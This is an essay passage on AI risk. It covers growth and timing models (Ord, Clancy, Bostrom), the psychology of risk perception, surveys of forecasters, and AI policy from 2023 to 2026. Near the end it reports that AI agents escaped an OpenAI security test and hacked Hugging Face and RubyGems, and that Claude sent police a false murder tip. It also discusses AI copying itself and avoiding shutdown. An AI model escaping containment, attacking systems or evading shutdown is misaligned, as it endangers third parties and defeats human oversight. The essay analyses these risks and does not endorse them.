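Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of safety spending also assumes that governments use their wealth well. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and will do so however rich they are. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments already spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that governments' failure to spend well would have to be severe and lasting before slowing growth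 became the safer choice. In the newest version (2025), they argue that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high."

Accelerationists can cite this work, but it does not support Andreessen's hostility to regulation. In the model, growth makes people safer largely by leading them to accept strict rules sooner.

### Progress that brings its own end closer

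In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Toby Ord argues that the usual case for faster progress leaves out how humanity will end. He considers a burst of progress that puts everything, from medicine to moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been.

A hypothetical civilization lasts ten years, and its quality of life rises by one point a year, from 1 in the first year to 10 in the last, for a total of 55. A burst of progress would let it start at 2 instead.

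- If an asteroid ends the civilization on a fixed date, quality runs from 2 to 11 over ten years, and the total rises to 65.
- If the civilization ends because of something people invent when quality reaches 10, it has only nine years, from 2 to 10, and the total falls to 54.

In the second case, people skip a year at the start and get nothing in exchange. In the example of the ten risky inventions, going faster would leave the total risk at 10 percent, but if the disaster came, it would come sooner.

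Ord argues that evidence of how much progress has improved life isn't enough to decide whether to speed it up, because that decision also depends on whether human inventions will cause humanity's end. He does not argue that progress is bad, and he calls himself a natural optimist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe one way faster progress could lengthen humanity's future, but it works only for dangers that shrink as technology advances and wealth grows. Ord is open to speeding up only particular kinds of progress, such as better institutions, even if that means delaying some technology.

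### Science and engineered viruses

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy tries to quantify a similar tradeoff. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science may also let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. He leaves out the risks of AI itself, partly because most progress in AI happens at companies rather than at the academic institutions he wants to assess.

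Clancy finds that, if extinction is impossible, science is worth accelerating unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15 percent of people every year. With 8 billion people alive, that is 12 million deaths a year. He compares this limit with forecasts from a tournament in which about 170 people debated such risks. Half were superforecasters, who have strong records on short-term questions, and the other half were mostly specialists in the risks. Both groups' forecasts were well below the limit.

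The risk of extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy estimates that yearly extinction risk is 140 times as high under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, faster science is a mistake under the specialists' figures for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. By simple proportion, the superforecasters' figures would raise that threshold to 14,000 years or more. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, but their good track records come from questions that resolved within a few years.

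### The best timing for people now alive

Nick Bostrom showed in 2003 that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, given how many people might live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead considers only the interests of people alive now. Because they will all die without a medical revolution, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

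The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. Building it at once would then raise life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

risk < 97 percent

This is the same calculation as Jones's about longer lives, but with a much longer lifespan. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

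Life expectancy is a poor guide to such a bet. Even a 96 percent risk of death would raise it, because a 4 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages 56 years, but hardly anyone would accept that bet. Bostrom himself notes that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. In later versions of the model, he values each extra year less than the one before, which lengthens the best delay somewhat.

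People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk of launching today is *p* and it falls at a continuous rate *r*, Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

delay = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m₁* the rate afterward (1/1,400). It gives the following delays:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
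|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves almost nothing, and it need not last long if the research works very quickly. The longest delays make sense when research progresses at a rate between these extremes.

However, the formula overstates the harm of a short delay. It turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, starting now. Bostrom also gives the actual number of deaths, 170,000 a day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Most people now alive would survive a ten-year delay. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.8 percent in the formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. Accounting for the aging of today's population would shorten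 it somewhat.

Someone who cares mainly about future generations should wait longer still, because for them the main drawback of delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the same method gives a delay of about 29 years. Even then, the optimal delay leaves some AI risk. Binder's 2021 essay *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* also weighs AI risk against other dangers to humanity, and concludes that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

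Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He favors developing superintelligence quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, because he expects safety research to go fastest when developers have an unreleased system to study. The advice depends on developers being able to contain the system during the pause, which Yudkowsky doubts. It also requires them to stop when a rival may be only months behind. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could push the work into military programs or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban.

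The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent." Bostrom says he is not advocating any particular policy. He wrote in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance, though it may be part of a better one.

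### Measured and guessed inputs

Some of the numbers in these calculations come from data, but the ones that matter most for AI do not.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Growth without AI (2% a year) | Measured over 150 years in the United States |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | Estimated from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk |
| How fast extra income loses value (*γ*) | Estimated from choices about work and saving, usually above 1 |
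| Growth with advanced AI (10% a year) | Guessed |
| Length of life with advanced AI (200 or 1,400 years) | Guessed, though the second uses real death rates of 20-year-olds |
| Chance of extinction | Guessed, or taken from forecasts that disagree widely |
| How fast research makes AI safer | Guessed |
| Weight given to future generations | A moral judgment |

Even estimates based on data become unreliable for risks and gains this large. The extra pay a worker accepts for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death doesn't show what they would accept for a 1-in-10 risk, and nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in income.

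Of these guesses, researchers have the best chance of improving the one about safety research. They could, for example, hide dangerous flaws in test models every year and record what share other teams find. If the share rises quickly, a delay of a few years could prevent a great many expected deaths. If it doesn't rise at all, the case for delay needs another basis, such as time to agree on a treaty.

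## Why people hold the stance they hold

The most important numbers in the debate about AI are guesses, and people who know the same facts guess very differently. Researchers have studied similar disagreements about nuclear power since the 1970s. People may disagree because they have seen different evidence, have different temperaments, want different kinds of society, or profit from the view they hold. All four explanations are common, and each may be partly right.

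### Dread and unfamiliarity

In a 1979 study, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The groups included 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students and 15 experts in risk assessment.

| | League of Women Voters | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1st | 1st | 20th |
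| Motor vehicles | 2nd | 5th | 1st |
| X-rays | 22nd | 17th | 7th |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year. The other groups also knew that nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year, fewer by their estimate than almost anything else on the list, but they thought it could kill a great many in a disastrous one. So the groups disagreed partly about whether "risk" means the average toll or the worst that could happen, and people who argue about AI often disagree about the same thing.

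Slovic then looked for the qualities that make a hazard seem risky, and found that most fall into two clusters. *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Risk Governance in Decommissioning* describes the first, "dread," as covering catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and a lack of control. The second, "unknown risk," covers unfamiliar and poorly understood hazards, often with delayed or invisible effects. Slovic plotted many hazards on these two scales, in what *Mapping acceptance* calls a "cognitive map," and nuclear power scored high on both. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would probably score high on both too.

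Unfamiliarity may make a technology seem riskier even when it is safer. Respondents to the survey in *A data-driven modeling of public acceptance for fusion energy* rated both fusion and ordinary nuclear energy, and they saw fusion as riskier (1.53 on average against 1.32), although a fusion reactor can't melt down. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 8.41).

Slovic's theory is better at explaining why people fear reactors more than cars than why one person fears reactors and their neighbor doesn't. His early studies averaged many people's ratings of each hazard, which hid the differences between individuals. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that dread and novelty explained only about 20 percent of those differences.

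People tend to judge a technology they like as both safer and more useful, a habit psychologists call the affect heuristic. In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people linked low risk with high benefit more strongly when they had to answer quickly. Reading about the benefits of nuclear power could also lower people's estimates of its risks, even though the text didn't mention them. In the same way, hope about what AI might do for medicine, or anger about what it does to artists, could change how dangerous people think it is.

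### Worldviews and their critics

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Aaron Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that people choose which dangers to worry about in ways that defend the society they want. Egalitarians distrust powerful companies and so look for harm in industrial technology. Individualists want free markets and worry more about regulation. People who value hierarchy tend to accept risks that the proper authorities have approved. The theory also applies to Wildavsky, whose preference for trial and error may partly reflect his own worldview.

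The legal scholar Dan Kahan tested this theory with questionnaires and experiments. In 2009 he and his colleagues asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. Egalitarians and individualists gave similar answers without further information, but very different ones after reading the same balanced account of risks and benefits. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans, people with opposing worldviews disagreed more about climate change and nuclear power if they were good at science and mathematics, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the disagreement.

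Sjöberg objected that worldviews explain only about 5 to 10 percent of the differences in how people perceive risks (a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3). Other critics note that Kahan's scales measure opinions on matters such as government interference. Using them to predict someone's view of an industry that the government regulates may therefore just be predicting one political opinion from another.

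Americans have not yet divided over AI in this way. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed but not polarized views, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trust scientists to look after the public. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* reports that in 2024 and 2025 Americans viewed AI science more negatively than climate science, but their views of AI science depended less on their politics. They gave AI scientists the lowest marks on unintended consequences. Kahan's nanotechnology experiment suggests that a political divide could still appear as people hear more about AI.

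Polls also suggest that many people do not have a single attitude to technology. Bisconti Research's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2025) found that 72 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy. In the spring of 2026, only 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If both polls are accurate, at least 30 percent of Americans favor nuclear energy without expecting AI to do good:

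72 − 42 = 30 percent

A survey that asked the same people both questions would be a better test, since it could show whether those who fear one technology are more likely to fear the other.

Most people who feel very well informed about nuclear energy support it, but this doesn't show that knowing more makes people less afraid. Bisconti Research (2026), which has often polled for the nuclear industry, found that 75 percent of this group strongly favor nuclear energy and only 4 percent strongly oppose it. People who already like nuclear power may read more about it. Americans also felt less well informed in 2026 than a year earlier, yet they had become more favorable.

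### What AI researchers think

Researchers know far more than the public about how AI works, but they disagree widely about where it will lead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which most researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

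Only 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to AI Impacts' survey took part, so researchers worried about AI might have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," and the organizers paid participants. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit because of the questions about extinction.

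The best check is to compare researchers by how much they had thought about the subject. Those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that AI safety activists did not produce the result, but it also suggests that the figure doesn't come from careful study. Some researchers may say "5 percent" to mean that something is unlikely but possible. Or studying the arguments may make some people more worried and others less, leaving the median unchanged.

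### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence, sharing it should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were skeptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at the foundation that funded the study and by other members of the effective altruism movement.

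For eight weeks they read, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They then gave new estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The skeptics' arguments account for at most part of the small fall in the concerned group's estimates. Of the six members who lowered theirs, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to the risk.

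Misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether AI would become powerful. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow:

- how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, including physical work
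- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult
- how well society would respond to the danger

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The two groups were much closer on the chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being. The skeptics put it at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent.

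The two groups started these forecasts from different reference classes. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated.

Evidence might still change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to find questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would shift their estimates. For many participants, the best question was about as informative as one that would move a worried forecaster's estimate from 25 percent to 6 percent if the answer was reassuring, and to 30 percent if it was not. But the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared more about progress in making AI safe, and the skeptics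 cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. One of the best shared questions was whether testers would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical skeptic only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed so strongly, so it can't show how hard it is to persuade anyone else. Undecided people may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk and discussion at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. But this audience had chosen to come and was already very worried, and nobody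 checked whether the change lasted.

People who estimate very different odds can also give similar advice. One skeptic wrote that a 1 percent risk was high, and another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1 percent or 25 percent.

### What later forecasts have shown

Forecasters can already check some of their nearer-term predictions, though not yet who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from its 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and specialists. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent. Specialists did better, at 24.6 percent, but were also too cautious.

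Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about existential risk than inaccurate ones. A good record on short-term questions therefore does little to show whose forecasts for the end of the century to believe.

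In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds a similar pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. In late 2024, AI researchers' median guess was that AI would first solve a mathematics problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI model's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The skeptics' belief that the world changes slowly has therefore been a poor guide to AI's abilities and a better guide to its economic effects.

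Some experts have changed their minds about how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel in 2025 and 2026 how important AI would be by 2040. The share of experts who rated "technology of the century," on a par with electricity, as the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. Evidence seems to change people's views of AI's power more easily than their views of whether it will end in disaster.

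### Experts and the public

The same panel lets us compare experts with the public. The first two rows show the share of people who agreed. The last row shows the median estimate from data the Forecasting Research Institute collected a month later.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
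| Chance by 2050 that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Experts and superforecasters expect both more good and more harm from AI than the public does. This doesn't fit the affect heuristic, under which people who like a technology think it safer. Experts probably give higher estimates of both because they expect AI to be more powerful. Individuals within each group may still follow the heuristic, since group averages would not show it. On one question, experts were as pessimistic as the public, with about two-thirds of each group expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

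### Geoffrey Hinton's mood

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology's dangers. Fisher and Severini cite his view that optimists and pessimists about technology differ in disposition and mood, and his remark in an interview that he is "mildly depressed." But in that interview, Hinton was claiming to judge risk accurately. He said that optimists underestimate the chance of misfortunes such as a serious illness in the family, that pessimists think them certain, and that mildly depressed people estimate the chance somewhere in between and are usually right.

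The evidence that depressed people judge more accurately is weak. In 2012 the psychologists Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies and found an advantage of 0.07 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. Hinton's mood is therefore no reason to trust his forecast. It is also a poor explanation for his change of mind, because he had worked on AI for decades before he warned about it, and the new abilities of language models had surprised him.

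Temperament has the most influence where the evidence leaves a wide range of reasonable answers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and nothing visible narrows that range. If a star stands for a bad outcome, a gloomy person may say 4 in 6 and a cheerful one 1 in 6 without either making a mistake. Asking for a single number hides this range. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that people make up a number when it is too vexing to keep track of everything that matters.

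Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bengio also began campaigning against AI's dangers in 2023, while LeCun says he isn't worried. The three know much the same science, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the split. But LeCun does have a technical reason for his view, since he doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He also runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

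### Whether warnings serve the companies

Cynics have three explanations for why AI companies say their products might kill everyone. The warnings may advertise how powerful the products are, distract people from present harms such as plagiarism, or persuade governments to pass rules that only big companies can afford to follow. In October 2026, Alexander called all three explanations "clearly false."

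His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Most of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey were academics, and 72 percent of them wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. So many independent researchers share the worry that the companies can't have invented it, though outside experts may be less worried than he claims. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei's 25 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades with its expert panel's 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

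Alexander also points out that the leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei debated with Yudkowsky and others how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety. Other people risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million.

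This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but people with sincere fears can still be biased about what to do. Someone who has always feared a reckless race may find it easy to believe that the world is safer with their own company in the lead.

Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be incredibly dumb. Telling the world that a product could kill everyone is a risky way to advertise it. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The claim that companies want rules that would hurt their rivals is more plausible. A $20 million safety test would barely affect a company with $20 billion in revenue, but a startup may have to close. A company can honestly fear AI and still prefer the rules that hurt its rivals most. So Alexander's argument is a good reply to the claim that the companies made up the danger, but a weaker reason to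 accept the rules they propose.

### The same test for investors

The first two of Alexander's tests also apply to the optimism of investors such as Andreessen. People without a stake in AI share some of it, since most of the superforecasters expect AI to do good. But they also expect serious accidents, which Andreessen's manifesto hardly mentions. It is hard to say whether he was an optimist before he had something to gain, because he has made his living from technology since the early 1990s. The ideas are older than his investments, though. Julian Simon, a professor, made similar arguments about growth decades earlier.

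The investors have more to gain from their advice, because fewer rules would make their investments more valuable. Some of them spend heavily on political campaigns to get fewer rules. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares people in the AI industry who dismiss the danger to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. But he has a stake too, because he researches AI safety, a field that attracts more money when people are afraid.

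Dismissing everyone with a stake would also have made forecasts worse. Todd found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic about the speed of progress. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. When Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted the breakthrough in mathematics in 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy."

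### When a motive should affect trust

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A greedy investor can be right that AI will cure diseases, and a depressed scientist can be right that it will kill people. If they give arguments, others can check them regardless of motive, as they would check a mathematical proof.

Motives matter when people have to take someone's word. What counts then is whether the person would have said something different if the facts had been different. Suppose that half of all used cars are sound. A dealer calls 99 percent of the sound ones sound, but also 95 percent of the bad ones. An independent mechanic says the same of 90 percent of the sound cars and only 20 percent of the bad ones. If each of them tells a buyer that a car is sound, the chance that it really is sound is

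dealer: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51 percent

mechanic: 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.20) ≈ 82 percent

A car dealer on commission would praise almost any car, so a buyer learns very little from his praise, even when it is true. Temperament can have the same effect as a commission. Someone who has predicted disaster from every new technology gives little information by predicting it from AI, and the same is true of someone who has welcomed them all. A change of mind is more informative, as is a statement that costs the speaker money.

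AI companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders cannot check. A company's report of an embarrassing failure is more credible than a report of a clean result, because the company had a reason to hide the failure. For clean results, it is better to rely on testers who are paid the same whatever they find and who can publish without the company's permission.

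## How the stances have entered AI policy since 2023

Officials who write AI rules must take much of their advice from people with a stake in the outcome. Since 2023 those people have published open letters, drafted bills and paid for election campaigns. Most of the resulting laws and speeches combine hope about AI with fear, either of the technology itself or of falling behind a rival.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

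In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The signers wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive." Like the strong precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build. But the signers also looked forward to "a flourishing future with AI." More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company that month, but no major laboratory paused.

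Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement presents existential risk as real but contains no specific policy proposal, so Sam Altman and Dario Amodei could sign it and continue building larger models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom's calculation of the best delay supports him. But governments could have used six months to draft laws and train inspectors, neither of which requires studying a dangerous model.

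In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made the developers of the most expensive models responsible for preventing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later, he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53.

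| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Very large models from companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Before release | Take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or $500 million in damage | Publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks |
| Off switch | Required | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
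| Largest fine | A share of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation |

In his veto message, Newsom accepted the precautionary premise of SB 1047, agreeing with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so it could miss a dangerous small model and give the public a false sense of security. He also worried about holding back innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But a law based only on use would do little about a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

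SB 53 grew out of a report that Newsom commissioned from academics, who recommended a policy of "trust but verify," partly because tobacco and oil companies had kept evidence of harm from the public. In Wildavsky's terms, SB 1047 relied on anticipation, while SB 53 relies more on resilience. It requires companies to disclose their plans and report serious failures, and it protects whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same kinds of measures.

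SB 53 is weak because it gives the state no power to stop a model. Its definition of a serious incident is also narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. The law probably did not require Anthropic to report the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

### Vance in Paris and the Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance made the optimist's case in February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a big company asks for safety rules, since the rules may protect it from competitors. Andreessen and other startup investors make the same argument. Vance assumed that delay is harmful and that warnings are often self-serving, but he did not say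 how likely a disaster would have to be to justify concern about safety.

The Trump administration turned this outlook into policy in July 2025 with *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. The plan calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry and describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason to doubt the appeal to an "early stage", since that is when a technology is easiest to change.

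The plan is more cautious than Vance's speech. Under it, federal scientists are to test the most advanced models for national security risks and fund research into how models work internally. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. Even the plan's main argument for speed is based on a fear that China will dominate AI if the United States slows down. Jonas's rule of listening to the bad prophecy first doesn't determine whether this fear or the fear of AI should take priority.

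### Whether states may regulate AI

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Technology companies complained that they could not follow 50 different sets of rules, and in May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Many of the ban's opponents were conservatives who usually opposed regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's best-known allies in the House, had voted for the bill without noticing the ban. She later opposed the ban, writing that people have "no idea what AI will be capable of in the next 10 years." Her argument was precautionary, since she took ignorance about AI's future as a reason to keep the power to act. Other opponents wanted to protect children from chatbots or musicians from AI imitation, and had no particular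 view about whether AI could cause human extinction.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order stating that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

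People who fear AI can also want a single national law, if it is strict enough. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, divides optimists from pessimists mainly because Congress has offered so little to replace the state rules.

### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behavior. It also puts the burden of proof on the makers of high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants. They must show that their products meet safety standards before selling them, as makers of new medicines must.

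In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay many of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices would not take effect until August 2028. The Commission said the technical standards were not ready and companies needed relief from the cost of compliance. A year earlier, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's economic lag.

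This argument concerns the downsides of delay and does not depend on AI being safe. The Commission kept the bans, the duty to show that a product is safe before selling it, and most of the rules for the largest general-purpose models. Its changes mostly concerned the ordinary business software that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to spread slowly anyway.

### A resignation and a call to slow down

American politicians paid much more attention to catastrophic risk in the autumn of 2026, after a series of cyberattacks by AI systems. In July, hundreds of AI agents broke out of an OpenAI security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Conley (2026) recounts in *'Hit the Brakes'* that OpenAI's agents had broken into RubyGems, an online coding service, earlier that year.

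On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that its technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of building a large model. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Within days, Coxon's posts had helped unite three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

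Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after the resignation. He gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

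1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise forbid such deals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach a verifiable agreement with authoritarian ones.

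Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, now that the models are capable enough to study.

Some politicians wanted much stronger measures. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, arguing that people racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes instead of easing off the gas. Representative Ro Khanna wanted to ban self-improving AI and make companies criminally liable for what their systems do. Liability could make companies more careful about hacking and fraud, but it would be a weaker deterrent against extinction because penalties could not be enforced afterward.

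### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On September 14 Trump called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex," and that he and his podcast co-hosts linked the warnings about AI to the growing threat from open-source AI. That claim conflicts with the suggestion that strict rules would bankrupt Anthropic. If they would, the warnings are a poor way for the company to protect itself from cheaper competitors.

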